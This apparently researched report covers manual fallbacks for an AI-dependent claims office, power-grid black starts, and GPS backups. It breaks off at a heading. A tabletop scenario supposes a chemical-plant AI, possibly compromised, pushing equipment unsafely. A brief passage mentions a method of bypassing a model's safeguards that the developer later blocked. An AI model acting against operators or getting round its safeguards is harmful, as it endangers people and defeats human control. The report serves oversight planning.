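| Test | In the claims office | What it can reveal | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading through the plan | Someone who didn't write it rings every number and opens every form | Missing names, dead phone numbers, expired passwords | False confidence |
| Tabletop exercise | Managers and handlers talk through an outage during a storm | Steps nobody planned, and disputes over who decides | People may overrate what they could do |
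| Simulator session | Handlers decide old claims with the AI off | Speed, errors and weak skills | Staff time, and flattering results if the cases are tidy |
| Partial switch-off | The AI stops deciding windscreen claims for a day | Practical obstacles, such as payment limits set too low | Delays and mistakes for some customers |
| Unannounced full switch-off | A supervisor turns off every AI tool on a busy morning | Whether staff notice, find the plan and reach each other | Delays and mistakes for everyone |

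Just talking through an outage can expose large gaps in preparation. *When systems go dark*, a sponsored article in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Aspirus Health, a US hospital group, ran five tabletop drills on losing its computers and found that many staff had never practised keeping records on paper. About 55 per cent of the gaps lay in how departments worked rather than in IT, so the people who do the work should take part in the drills. UHN, a Toronto hospital network, learned from its own tabletop drill that it should declare a widespread outage early.

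A simulator session also provides times and error counts. In July 2024, 60 staff at a South Korean hospital sat at computers in one room and treated seven simulated outpatients during a simulated outage of the records system. *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff completed every case, in 25 to 47 minutes each. But the hospital receives about 3,500 outpatients a day, so the session couldn't show whether the hospital's backup would cope with normal volume.

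Live tests have the same weakness if they happen at quiet times. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital with 1,936 inpatients that switched off its information system from 2:00 to 3:30 one morning for an upgrade. Staff issued 22 prescriptions in that time, about one every four minutes. The US hospital group Southcoast Health ran a harder test by taking its records system offline at 10 a.m. on a Wednesday without warning staff. This Week Health's *Leveraging DevOps for an Innovation Startup and Crisis Leadership with Jim Feen* (2026) reports that all the leaders surveyed wanted to repeat the exercise, but their approval doesn't show how patients fared.

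These drills removed records systems. There is much less evidence on removing AI. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten heavy users of language models, six of them students, who went four working days without the tools. Participants often underestimated how long tasks would take, accepted lower standards in their writing, and put some work off until the AI came back. One said she would not have joined if she had had a coding assignment that week. A voluntary trial can therefore miss the tasks that people can't do without AI. No AI Fridays, a half-joking campaign, urges software teams to give up AI for a day each week but offers no measured results.

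### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it | Example target |
|---|---|---|
| Time to safe manual control | From the start of the fault until staff can provide the minimum service and keep it up | One hour for emergency calls, one day for claims |
| Errors without AI | Share of staff decisions that a senior handler later judges wrong | 3 per cent |
| Volume handled | Claims fully decided each day, with postponed ones counted as undone | 400, including every urgent claim |
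| Share of staff who have taken part | People on the standby list who have decided claims without AI in the past two months | All 42 |

Recovery time should be measured from when the fault starts, not when a manager declares an outage. If the AI fails at 9:00, someone notices at 11:00 and staff are answering calls by 11:30, the office took two and a half hours to recover.

The number of people who take part in a drill is of little use without the number who should have taken part. Houston Methodist, a Texas hospital group, reports 396 responses to a downtime drill that covered all areas of its hospitals. To judge readiness, it would also need to know how many people on each shift would have to work through an outage.

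### Testing with planted errors

Real mistakes may be too rare to test people on, so Gan and Gan propose planting known errors in work that someone has already checked. The office could take closed claims, insert a wrong policy limit or an inflated bill into some of them, and ask handlers to review them all without AI.

If handlers catch a share r of errors in the long run, their chance of finding all n planted errors is rⁿ. At a rate of 80 per cent, they would find all of 14 only 4.4 per cent of the time, so finding all 14 supports a detection rate above 80 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. At the same confidence, finding all of 29 supports a rate above 90 per cent, and finding all of 59 supports a rate above 95 per cent. If the office allows one miss, it needs 22, 46 or 93 planted errors for these three rates. It should choose the number beforehand, because extending a test after a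 miss gives weak handlers a second chance. Many good handlers would also fail a small test. Those who catch 90 per cent of errors would find all of 14 only 23 per cent of the time.

Handlers could catch every error by rejecting every claim, so the office must include sound claims in the test and count how many are wrongly rejected. The test still covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. Handlers who know they are being tested may also check more carefully than usual. The office could avoid this by planting errors in live work, but someone must keep a list of them and remove each one before it affects a customer.

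In a German exercise that Bae and colleagues describe, testers fed manipulated readings to the patient monitors used by 20 intensive care nurses. Only about 60 per cent recognised that something was wrong with the equipment. With so few nurses, the true share could be from about 36 to 81 per cent.

### Telling weak skill from deference and silent failure

When staff who use an automated checker miss errors, they may lack skill, they may be deferring to the tool, or the tool itself may have got worse. Gan and Gan separate these causes by testing the staff alone, the staff with the checker, and the checker alone. They score each test with a standard measure of sensitivity:

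d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound work wrongly stopped)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations. If the staff and the checker use independent evidence, the square of their combined score is the sum of the squares of their individual scores.

Suppose every test wrongly stops 5 per cent of sound claims. Handlers alone catch 50 per cent of errors, which gives a d′ of 1.645, or 2.71 when squared. The checker alone catches 80 per cent, for a d′ of 2.5, or 6.25 squared. Together they should score 8.96 squared, which means catching about 91 per cent. The office could interpret other results like this:

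| Result | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Handlers alone catch 20 per cent | Weak skill | Practice or teaching |
| Handlers and checker together still catch only 80 per cent | Handlers defer to the checker, or miss the same errors | Have handlers decide before they see its answer |
| The checker alone falls from 80 to 60 per cent on new claims | Silent degradation | Find the cause, and use the fallback if the answers are bad enough |

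The office can distinguish deference from shared blind spots by looking at which errors handlers miss with the checker on. If handlers catch the same kinds of errors when working alone, they are probably deferring to the checker. A checker that reports only "pass" or "fail" also adds less than the sum predicts, because its output doesn't include a confidence level.

These tests need many cases. With 100 faulty and 100 sound claims, the handlers' true detection rate in this example could be from about 31 to 69 per cent. A test of this size can reveal a serious weakness but not a small decline since the last test.

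### Could the organisation last 72 hours?

One proposed standard is that an organisation should be able to run for 72 hours without AI, under stress, starting this week. A hypothetical tabletop exercise at a chemical plant shows what this might involve. For three years, AI has sorted alarms and recommended settings for a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling point. In the exercise, the AI starts pushing the column harder, the column's readings swing, and the security team sees suspicious activity in the AI system. Operators switch the AI off, while a separate emergency shutdown system stays armed.

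The operators expect to steady the column in 15 to 30 minutes. As they talk it through, they realise that their summary screen has gone, unsorted alarms fill the list, and newer colleagues don't know the normal manual settings. They also have to coordinate with neighbouring units, a job the AI used to do. They conclude that they could need considerably longer, though they would need a simulator or a live drill to find out how long. If crews kept missing a 30-minute safety limit in those tests, the plant might have to give the AI less to do. Sharma and Pursiainen accept greater autonomy in critical infrastructure only where people can take control in time.

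A 72-hour test includes nights, shift changes and people who didn't write the plan, but some interruptions last much longer. Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that John Riggi of the American Hospital Association tells hospitals to plan for 30 days or more, the typical recovery time after a ransomware attack. Public Sector Network's *The 72-Hour Myth* also calls a 72-hour plan insufficient.

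AI can also become unavailable for weeks. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). Fable 5 did not return worldwide until 1 July. If the claims office had depended on Fable 5 without a substitute, it would have worked by hand for 12 full working days. Processing 400 claims a day, it would have built up a backlog of 7,200. Clearing that at 1,200 claims a day would take 36 working days, because new claims would keep arriving. A three-day drill would have left a backlog of only 1,800. The office can estimate the effect of a longer outage from the number of claims it processes in a short drill, but it has to allow for staff getting tired and departments wanting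 their people back.

### When to switch off, and who decides

*Assured autonomy* (2025) recommends linking each warning signal to a trigger, an action and someone with authority to act. A serious breach might narrow what the AI may do, while a persistent one would return the work to a more cautious method. The claims office could write its rules like this:

| Trigger | Action | Who may order it |
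|---|---|---|
| Emergency reporting stops responding for five minutes | Staff answer the calls | Any handler |
| The AI gets a known-answer test case wrong | Hold its decisions on similar claims | Any handler |
| Ten errors in a week's sample of 250 claims | Staff decide all claims | The duty supervisor |
| The AI's decision contradicts the evidence in an urgent file | Hold that claim and check others like it | Any handler |

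Raising the weekly limit from 10 errors to 12 would reduce false alarms from one or two a year to about one every four years, but the office would catch a real failure in its first week only three times in five instead of four times in five. The office should choose the lower limit if a needless day of manual work does less harm than another week of bad decisions.

A lack of authority can be a bigger obstacle to stopping an AI system than a lack of technical means. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI and found that in about 80 per cent nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, cases of informational, economic and societal harm mostly lacked the legal or institutional authority for it, while cases involving physical harm or AI agents mostly lacked the technical means.

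People may not use a stop switch even when it is clearly marked and anyone is allowed to press it. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator at a station in Massachusetts. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. The claims office should therefore make one named person on each shift responsible for deciding when to stop the system, appoint a deputy, and have both practise making that decision. Its security team can investigate a suspected attack but shouldn't be able to delay an urgent stop.

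Stopping the AI can also do damage, just as riders can fall when an escalator halts suddenly. The office's instructions should explain how to stop it safely, for example by checking which payments the bank has already received before anyone resends them. They should also require staff to save the AI's logs and record what triggered the stop, who ordered it and why.

### Bringing the AI back

Most laws and standards give little guidance on restarting an AI system. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments and found that only seven contained binding requirements for stopping a system. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system could resume.

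As after any rollback, the office should first test the repair on the kind of claim that went wrong. Anthropic took a similar approach with Fable 5. After the government objected to a method of bypassing the model's safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier to block that method, then restored access in stages.

The AI should then return in advisory mode, in which it makes suggestions but staff decide. As in parallel running, handlers decide each claim before they see the AI's answer, and a senior handler settles disagreements. If the office decides 400 claims a day, a repaired AI with a 2 per cent error rate would get about eight wrong, and one still at 5 per cent about 20. Staff can tell within a day or two whether a fault of that size remains. After that, the office can hand live claims over to the AI in stages, as it did when it first adopted the system.

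### Signs of a fallback that exists only on paper

Some warning signs are visible without switching anything off:

- The plan tells staff to "go manual" but gives no names, volume or deadline.
- Night staff don't know who may switch off the AI.
- People on the standby list have left, or have never decided a claim without AI.
- The emergency computer has no backup power, or nobody knows its password.
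- Every drill took place at a quiet hour, with notice.
- Drills keep finding the same faults, or never find any.
- Managers call the organisation ready, but the people who would do the work disagree.

Inspectors can look for many of these in an ordinary visit. At Yale New Haven Hospital, disaster recovery staff dropped in on patient units to assess their readiness and train people on the spot, according to Yale New Haven Health's *Epic downtime drills ensure units are ready*. It also helps to ask front-line staff. In Black Book's *Nurses Week Report*, nurses' ratings of their readiness for a cyberattack gave a score of 37 out of 100. Realistic drills and the inclusion of bedside nurses in planning were among the lowest-rated areas. The index is preliminary and measures opinion rather than performance, but nurses may know about gaps that don't show in a written policy.

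### What drills cost

The main objection to live drills is that they reduce output and can cause the harm they are meant to prevent. If the claims office switched off its AI for a day, 600 claims would be delayed, and the backlog would take three working days to clear. Handlers in good practice would make about four more mistakes in 400 claims than the AI. Handlers who had lost their skills and had an error rate of 10 per cent would make 32 more than the AI. An office that suspects its staff have lost that much skill should test them on old files instead of live claims.

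The next drill is worth running if its cost is less than

chance of finding a serious flaw × chance of an outage that would expose it × loss the flaw would add

The first few drills are likely to be worth the most, as an invented example shows. Suppose a drill costs 10,000 and has a 30 per cent chance of finding a flaw that would add 500,000 to the cost of an outage. If the chance of an outage before the next drill is 12 per cent, the expected saving is 18,000. As the office fixes its flaws, the chance of finding another falls, and below about 17 per cent the drill costs more than it saves, unless the practice it gives staff makes up the difference.

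An organisation can also learn from interruptions that would happen anyway. Kaiser Permanente's *Test Your Cyber Readiness in Real Time* (2024) describes how hospitals can build an exercise around an actual network outage. The claims office could do the same when its supplier takes the AI down for maintenance, preferably during working hours.

During a deliberate switch-off, the office can keep the AI on standby, and it can end the drill if an urgent claimant has waited an hour. It could leave emergency reports out of the first few drills, but it would then have to test them separately, since they need the fastest fallback. Where a few minutes' delay could kill someone, as in intensive care, staff should practice the full switch-off in a simulator and limit live practice to tasks that a second person can check immediately.

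## Restarting a power grid from nothing

A black start means restarting a power grid without electricity from outside after a total shutdown. Grid operators cannot shut down a whole country's grid to test this, so they test parts of the process and use models to estimate the rest. Great Britain has never had a total shutdown, but it pays some power stations to be ready for one. Spain and Portugal had to restart their grids in April 2025.

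### Why power stations need electricity to start

A large gas or coal station needs electricity for its pumps, fans and control systems before it can generate any, and it normally takes this from the grid. Most wind and solar farms can't start alone either, because their electronics follow the voltage of a grid that is already live. After a total shutdown, most stations therefore can't restart until they receive power from another source.

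A nuclear station needs power even after it shuts down. When it loses its outside supply, diesel generators start automatically to keep it safe, but they don't help to restart the grid. During the 2025 blackout, four Spanish reactors running at full power shut down automatically, according to Spain's nuclear regulator, CSN (2026).

Restart plans depend on the few stations that can start without power from the grid. A hydroelectric dam needs little more than a battery or small diesel generator to open its gates, and some gas turbines have a diesel engine to turn them.

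### From one station to a whole grid

Once a self-starting station is running, engineers connect it to a larger station through a line isolated from the rest of the network. Most plans use this first supply to run the larger station's pumps and other equipment, according to CIGRE's *Power system restoration accounting for a rapidly changing power system*. American engineers call the route a cranking path. The two stations and the line between them form a power island, a small grid that runs separately from any other.

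The island needs customers, because generators run steadily only when people use about as much electricity as they produce. Operators reconnect customers in blocks, such as one district at a time. If a block takes more power than the generators are producing, they slow down and the grid's frequency (50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz, in Europe) starts to fall at this rate:

fall in hertz per second = extra demand × 50 ÷ (2 × H × S)

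Here S is the total capacity of the running generators, and H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in their spinning parts could supply full output, often about four. In an island with 500 megawatts of generators, a 25-megawatt block makes the frequency fall by about 0.3 hertz a second. On a 25,000-megawatt grid, the same block would have a fiftieth of the effect. According to a Spanish government report on the blackout, generators must stay connected indefinitely only above 48.5 hertz. The island's frequency would fall to that limit in about five seconds if its generators did not raise their output.

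Operators also can't be sure how much power a block will take. Fridges and heaters that have been off for hours all start at once, while factories may stay closed. Rooftop solar panels make the estimate harder. If operators misjudge a block, the island may collapse, forcing them to start again.

As more stations join, the blocks can get bigger. Operators then match the frequency, voltage and cycle timing of neighbouring islands before connecting them. Closing the switch between them at the wrong moment could damage equipment or shut down both islands.

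Much of the work of restarting a grid is manual. Control engineers choose the route, tell power stations when to start and decide which districts to reconnect. Crews may have to drive to substations that nobody can switch remotely. They need to talk to each other, but the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Great Britain's grid, warns that mobile phones and landlines may work only briefly after a national outage. Control rooms therefore need telephone and data links with their own backup power.

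### Spain and Portugal in April 2025

On 28 April 2025, rising voltage made Spanish generators disconnect one after another, and Spain and Portugal lost all supply within about 90 seconds. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a presentation of findings by the association of Europe's grid operators, lists several causes. One was that operators had to connect shunt reactors, which lower the voltage, by hand. Only about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and operators had no time to connect the rest before the collapse, though they did have time to manage the recovery.

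Most of the times below come from PAC World, a trade magazine. The rest come from Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025), Carbon Brief's *What we do* (2025) and the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:33 | Spain and Portugal lose all supply |
| 12:35 and 12:43 | Portugal's operator asks two stations to black start |
| 12:44 | The first line from France is live |
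| 13:04 | The link from Morocco is live |
| 15:30 | Spain has eight black-start islands |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Portugal's two islands are running |
| 18:36 | The first line from Spain to Portugal is live |
| 22:00 | Spain has 43 per cent of its expected demand back |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is fully restored |
| 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is fully restored |
| 07:00 | Spain has 99.95 per cent of its demand back |

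Portugal's transmission grid took about 12 hours to restore and Spain's about 16. Some Spanish customers waited longer, because restoring the transmission grid doesn't immediately restore power to every street. A restoration target therefore has to define what counts as restored.

Neighbouring grids made a large difference to the recovery. Spain had power from France 11 minutes after the collapse, and the Spanish government's report calls the links with France and Morocco fundamental to the fast recovery. These links supplied the first islands in Catalonia, the Basque Country and Andalusia, which then powered the equipment that gas-fired power stations needed to start. Portugal had to begin alone. According to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), it used black starts at two power stations and later got support from Spain. Its first island took more than three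 and a half hours from the first request to start running.

Black-start units sometimes failed to start, and several local network operators and large users had communication problems, according to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, a news article on the final report. The Portuguese news agency Lusa (2025) adds that operators had to rebuild some islands. The recovery continued despite these failures because Spain had several islands and neighbouring grids that still had power, whereas a plan that relied on one station might have stalled.

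The final report recommends mandatory black-start tests every three years, or after significant changes to a station's voltage control or protection systems, according to Digital Substation. European law already required a test at least every three years, so the test after a change is the more important addition. A station that passed two years ago may fail if engineers have since replaced its controls.

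### Texas in February 2021

Texas came within minutes of a total shutdown in February 2021, when extreme cold disabled power stations and gas supplies. Its grid operator, ERCOT, cut off millions of customers to prevent a collapse. More than half of the units that ERCOT relied on for a black start also had trouble during the freeze, because of the cold or a lack of fuel. The freeze therefore threatened both the grid and the means of restarting it. Texas has only weak links to neighbouring grids, so it could not have counted on the kind of help Spain got from France.

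A test on a mild day would not have revealed this weakness, since the unit might start perfectly when the pipeline has plenty of gas. Global Transmission reports that a joint study of the electricity and gas industries recommended gas storage, closer coordination between the two industries and restart plans with several options. Stations that can burn stored oil as well as gas would also help, although oil systems can freeze too.

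### Great Britain's restoration target

In 2021 the UK government announced a legal target for restarting the grid. The grid operator must be able to restore 60 per cent of demand in each region within 24 hours and all demand within five days, with arrangements in place by 31 December 2026. BEIS's *Introducing a new ‘Electricity System Restoration Standard’* (2021), a policy statement from the then business ministry, explains that an industry group first weighed the cost against the low likelihood and severe effects of a shutdown. The energy regulator, Ofgem, checks progress every year.

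NESO has to reach 60 per cent in each of the seven regions. A national target would let it restore London quickly and leave northern Scotland until last.

NESO can only estimate whether it would restore power in time. NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Assurance Framework 2025/26* (2024) put the average time to restore 60 per cent of demand at 33.7 hours, almost ten hours over the 24-hour limit. Full restoration would take 97 hours on average, within the five-day limit.

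NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Assurance Framework 2026/27*, a draft open for comment until February 2026, says that NESO will meet the deadline with the industry's cooperation. The plan depends heavily on reconnecting a block of customers every ten minutes, which NESO expects to cut the time to reach 60 per cent by about a third. That would reduce the earlier average to about 22.5 hours, but with an average so close to 24 hours, many restarts would still take longer than 24. The local network companies said they were confident of meeting the ten-minute interval, but their confidence is weaker evidence than a test.

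NESO also assumes in its model that one block in 20 fails to stay connected. If a region needed 30 blocks and each failed independently, the chance that all of them would stay connected would be 21 per cent. Cutting the failure rate to one in 100 would raise that chance to 74 per cent, and NESO estimates that the same cut would shorten the time to reach the 60 per cent target by 24 per cent.

The draft gives these other signs of readiness:

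| What NESO reports | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|
| It has completed 13 capability assessments of contracted stations and scheduled four more | Most tested part of the process; the most extensive one restored supplies and connected a second generator |
| Owners of 83 per cent of contracted generating capacity have confirmed that it will be able to last 72 hours without outside power by the deadline | The other 17 per cent, and stations without a restart contract |
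| It will finish restoration plans for all seven regions before December 2026 | Whether the plans work when several companies use them at once |
| It asks network companies whether they can reconnect the first customers within two and a half hours | Portugal took longer than that to establish its first island |

In 2024, only 202 of 443 companies with grid connection agreements, or 46 per cent, had met the 72-hour requirement for the 2026 target. That earlier figure is not directly comparable with the 83 per cent because it included many companies without restart contracts, but the restart also depends on their stations once the first islands are running.

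NESO is also introducing software that recommends restoration routes to control engineers. It could help tired engineers manage a complicated network, but it is one more system that has to work in a blackout. Under the earlier framework, yearly training will prioritise the software. Engineers should also practise without it so that they can restart the grid if the software fails.

### Plans, tests and training in the United States

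In the US, a grid operator's restart plan must meet *Reliability Standard EOP-005-3* from NERC, the body that sets reliability rules for North American grids. The standard requires the plan to list each black-start unit with its location, type and capacity. The plan must also identify the cranking paths and the first switches to operate, set safe limits for voltage and frequency, and explain how to reconnect areas and restore essential loads.

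Operators must also test each black-start unit at least once every three calendar years and train control-room staff in restoration every year. The test must show that the unit can start without help from the grid and energise a bus, a conductor that links generators to outgoing lines. If testers can't energise a bus during the test, they may instead confirm that the unit is able to do so.

In a joint review, the federal energy regulator (FERC) and NERC found that companies trained for a variety of outage scenarios and had full-time staff for their response and recovery plans. FERC and NERC (2016) still recommended making some of the rules clearer. Testing a single unit also leaves much of the restart route untested. In Australia, the AEMC Reliability Panel (2026), which advises on grid reliability, has asked for rule changes that would allow deeper testing of the network and of new restart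 routes.

### How the contracts pay, and what they cost

Great Britain has never had to restart its grid from nothing, so a station paid only for restarts would have had no income from them. Restart contracts therefore pay stations to be available, whether or not a blackout happens. The payments can cover extra equipment, stored fuel, staff training and tests. NESO buys two services. Self-starting stations create the first islands, which are separate powered sections of the grid. "Top-up" stations need outside power to start, but stay ready to join as soon as they get it.

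Black-start services cost little per person. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and Washington DC, has typically spent tens of millions of dollars a year on them, or roughly a dollar for each of the about 65 million people it serves. Great Britain's restart contracts have usually cost tens of millions of pounds a year, or very roughly a pound or two for each of about 30 million electricity customers.

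These figures understate the cost of a fast restart. Other stations have to prepare for 72 hours without outside power, and NESO lists their claims for compensation as a financial risk. Network companies need better switching and communications, and control room staff need time for exercises. Under the sizing rule for standby capacity, a service that cost £60 million a year and saved £6 billion in a shutdown would be worth buying if the yearly chance of a shutdown were above 1 per cent. That is a high chance for an event that has never happened in Great Britain, so the case for buying it depends on how much damage a faster restart would prevent.

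Payment also has to be high enough to keep stations in the scheme. Power Magazine reports that FERC and NERC, in a US study, urged grid operators to check whether black-start pay was adequate and to consider also paying the stations that start next, including for the cost of taking part in larger tests.

This capacity takes years to buy. NESO invited bids for south-east England in 2022 and awarded nine contracts in December 2023, with services due to begin in July 2025. In the South West and the Midlands, new services are not due until August 2027, eight months after the national deadline. NESO awarded no contracts in a separate competition for wind farms because it judged the bids neither economic nor efficient.

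### What carries over to services that depend on AI

Someone has to be responsible for buying restart capacity. In Great Britain that is NESO, which can choose stations in the right places and spread the cost across all customers. No equivalent body buys standby claims handlers for the whole insurance industry. Each insurer decides for itself, and may assume that it could hire from its rivals in an emergency. That would work only if the rivals were still operating, just as Spain can rely on France to help restart its grid only if the French grid is still running. An industry levy could pay for a shared reserve, but a regulator would first have to name someone to run it.

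The grid's restoration target would also suit insurance. An industry regulator could require insurers to decide all emergency claims within a few hours of losing their AI and resume normal service within a set number of days. It could set a separate target for each type of claim, as the grid does for each region, so that insurers couldn't meet the target by settling thousands of windscreen claims while house fire claims waited. Insurers could also adopt the grid's practice of testing after a change. If the claims office replaces its payment software, it should repeat its fallback test straight away instead of waiting for the next scheduled drill.

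The comparison is weaker for human skill. In a black start, people use machines to restart other machines and don't generate the country's electricity by hand, so the experience of grids is little evidence of whether handlers could replace an AI system for a month. Power from one station can replace power from another if the network can carry it, but a motor claims handler may not be able to assess a flooded house. Most black-start stations also sell electricity on ordinary days, which keeps their equipment and staff in use, while standby handlers may have no regular claims work.

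A blackout is also obvious, unlike silent degradation. Grid operators expect to restore the same system within days, but a restart plan is useless for an AI system that a regulator has permanently banned.

The grid's experience is most relevant to restarting AI services after an outage. Some power stations need electricity before they can generate any. Similarly, an AI service may need a login system that runs on the same failed computers, and the recovery instructions may be behind that login. The supplier needs at least one part that can start without the others, a written order for starting the rest, and a way for its engineers to talk while everything is down. It should then reconnect customers in groups. If they all reconnect at once and resend every failed request, they may overload the service, much as reconnecting a large block of customers can bring down a small power island.

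## Backups for satellite navigation

The United States passed a law in 2018 requiring a backup for the timing signals of GPS, its satellite navigation system, but as of late 2026 it still doesn't have one. GPS is free and rarely fails, and many organisations depend on it without knowing it. Great Britain, by contrast, pays every year for services to restart its electricity grid, though it has never had to use them.

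### How satellites supply position and time

Four satellite systems cover the whole world: the American GPS, the European Galileo, the Russian GLONASS and the Chinese BeiDou. Each satellite carries atomic clocks and continually broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver works out how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies that by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. But the receiver's own clock is cheap and slightly wrong, so every distance is wrong by the same amount:

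measured distance = true distance + c × error of the receiver's clock

Here c is the speed of light, about 300 metres per microsecond (a millionth of a second). The receiver has to find four unknowns, three for its position and one for its clock error, so it needs signals from at least four satellites. Once it knows the clock error, it also has very accurate time, so a chip that costs a few dollars can do a job that would otherwise need an atomic clock. Many organisations use the satellites only for the time.

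Mobile phone networks need precise time to keep neighbouring masts from interfering with each other. Power companies use it to monitor the grid and respond to faults at substations, and banks and exchanges use it to record the order of trades. Ports use satellite positioning, and their automatic cranes stop without it.

Most users of precise time have a local clock that takes over when the signal stops. Engineers call this reserve holdover. If the clock drifts at a constant rate, the reserve lasts for

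days of holdover = allowed error in seconds ÷ (drift per second × 86,400)

A 5G mast has to stay within about 1.5 microseconds of the correct time. A clock that gains or loses one part in 100 billion would stay within that limit for 1.7 days, and a clock ten times as stable would do so for 17 days. Financial rules in Britain and the EU allow high-speed traders an error of 100 microseconds, so the less stable clock would meet that requirement for almost four months.

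*Resilient Time Dissemination Market Study* (Flytkjær, 2024), from the consultancy London Economics, examined ten British uses of precise time. All ten relied on satellites to some extent. Their existing backups could generally handle a disruption of less than two to five days but not one lasting weeks.

### Jamming and spoofing

Satellite signals are very weak when they reach the ground. A GPS satellite is about 20,000 kilometres away, and its signal is about as strong as one from a 500-watt transmitter at that distance. Because a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, a one-watt jammer one kilometre away produces a signal about 800,000 times as strong (20,000² ÷ 500).

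Some motorists use jammers to stop their employers from tracking them. In April 2017 a driver parked at Nantes airport in France and forgot to switch one off. Flytkjær and Sabri (2023), in *The economic impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS*, report that the jammer disrupted aircraft tracking and delayed several flights until the authorities found it.

Jamming usually causes an obvious failure. Spoofing, the transmission of false signals, is more like silent degradation, because the receiver keeps giving a position, but the wrong one. In a 2013 experiment, University of Texas researchers led a superyacht off course without its crew or instruments detecting it. Ships in Shanghai have appeared to be moving in circles hundreds of metres inland.

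Some receivers can detect a fault by comparing several satellite systems. On 1 April 2014, GLONASS satellites broadcast incorrect positions for themselves. In Asia, receivers that also used GPS and BeiDou could identify the system that disagreed with the other two and ignore it. In Europe, receivers had only GPS and GLONASS to compare, and some averaged the right position with the wrong one. An insurer that checks one AI model against another has the same difficulty, since it can't tell from a disagreement which model is wrong. Extra satellite systems also do little against common-cause failures, such as a jammer that blocks them all.

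Interference has become common near war zones. The airline association IATA reported that GPS signal losses rose 220 per cent between 2021 and 2024. OPSGROUP, a network of flight crews and dispatchers, estimated that spoofing affected about 1,500 flights a day in August 2024, up from about 300 in January. At sea, the data company Windward counted about 970 ships a day with disrupted signals in and around the Gulf during the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025.

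*GPS Backup at Home* (2026), a column by the RNT Foundation, which campaigns for GPS backups, reports that Georgia Tech has identified 22 hot spots of interference with shipping around the world, but says interference is not yet a huge problem in the United States. The count measures disruption, which need not lead to accidents because most crews have other ways to navigate.

### Comparing the backups

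No single backup replaces everything that satellites provide. The figures below are typical values, and actual performance varies with the equipment and the location.

| Backup | Where it works | Accuracy | What can stop it | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eLoran (ground radio) | About 1,000 km or more from each mast | 10 to 20 m near a station that broadcasts corrections; time to within a microsecond | Damage to masts, long power cuts | A new receiver and aerial |
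| Aviation beacons | In the air, usually within 130 to 240 km of a beacon | A few hundred metres to several kilometres | Loss of beacons | Equipment that most aircraft already carry |
| Inertial sensors | Anywhere | Error grows by 1 to 2 km an hour | A wrong starting position, drift | High-grade sensors, which airliners already carry |
| Atomic clocks | Anywhere, for time only | Within a microsecond for days or weeks | Drift | A clock at every site |
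| Fibre timing | Fixed sites on the network, for time only | Well within a microsecond | Cut cables, failed network equipment | A connection and timing equipment |
| Low-orbit satellites | Worldwide | Tens of metres; time to within a microsecond | Severe solar storms, strong jammers | A new receiver and usually a subscription |
| Celestial navigation | Under a clear sky with a visible horizon | 2 to 4 km | Cloud, lack of practice | A sextant, an almanac, an accurate watch and a trained person |

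An eLoran mast broadcasts at low frequency and high power, so jamming it over a wide area would take a large aerial and a lot of electricity. A pocket device that blocks GPS has no effect on it. But eLoran doesn't measure height, and it isn't precise enough to position a shipping container. Low-orbit satellites are closer to the ground than GPS satellites, so their signals can be much stronger, but a solar storm could disable both kinds of satellite.

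Inertial sensors measure every turn and change of speed, and a computer adds these up to track the vehicle from a known starting point. Nobody can jam them, but small errors build up over time. The sensors can guide a ship or aircraft through a short period of interference, but after ten hours the vehicle might be 10 to 20 kilometres from where the crew thinks it is.

Combining backups gives better coverage than using any one alone. According to the RNT Foundation's *5 DOT Awards for CPNT Show Continued Engagement, But Challenges Remain* (2025), a US government report found that existing technology was mature enough for use. The report concluded that signals from space and ground transmitters, synchronised by fibre, would meet national needs.

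The oldest backup is celestial navigation, a manual skill in which a navigator uses a sextant to measure the angle between a star and the horizon. The angle and the exact time place the ship somewhere on a line across the chart, and a second star gives another line that crosses the first at the ship's position. The method still needs accurate time, because at the equator a watch that is four seconds wrong shifts the position by one nautical mile (1.85 kilometres). The US Naval Academy dropped its course in celestial navigation and then brought it back in 2015. The skill can keep a ship safe in mid-ocean, but it cannot replace the satellite signals that ports and phone networks use. Flytkjær and Sabri warn that many people have lost the equipment and the ability to use older methods, including paper maps.

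### A deliberately small network of beacons

The FAA has kept part of an older system as a fallback for GPS. Its VOR radio beacons show pilots their direction from a point on the ground. As GPS spread, the agency decided to cut the number of these beacons in the contiguous United States from 896 to about 590. It calls the remaining beacons the Minimum Operational Network.

The FAA sized the VOR network to serve pilots who lose GPS. An aircraft at 5,000 feet or higher should be able to navigate by VOR to an airport no more than 100 nautical miles away and land there using ground-based equipment. At 120 knots, that could take 50 minutes. The pilot may land far from the planned destination, and the network can't support the usual volume of direct flights. Because the minimum service is clearly defined, the FAA can remove a beacon if the remaining ones still provide it.

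Most aircraft equipped to fly in cloud already have a VOR receiver, so their pilots can use the network without buying anything. Many airliners can also find their position from their distances to other beacons, so the network mainly protects smaller aircraft. But pilots must also know how to navigate by beacons, and nearly all of the experienced airline pilots in Casner and colleagues' simulator test made significant errors when they tried.

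### What an outage would cost

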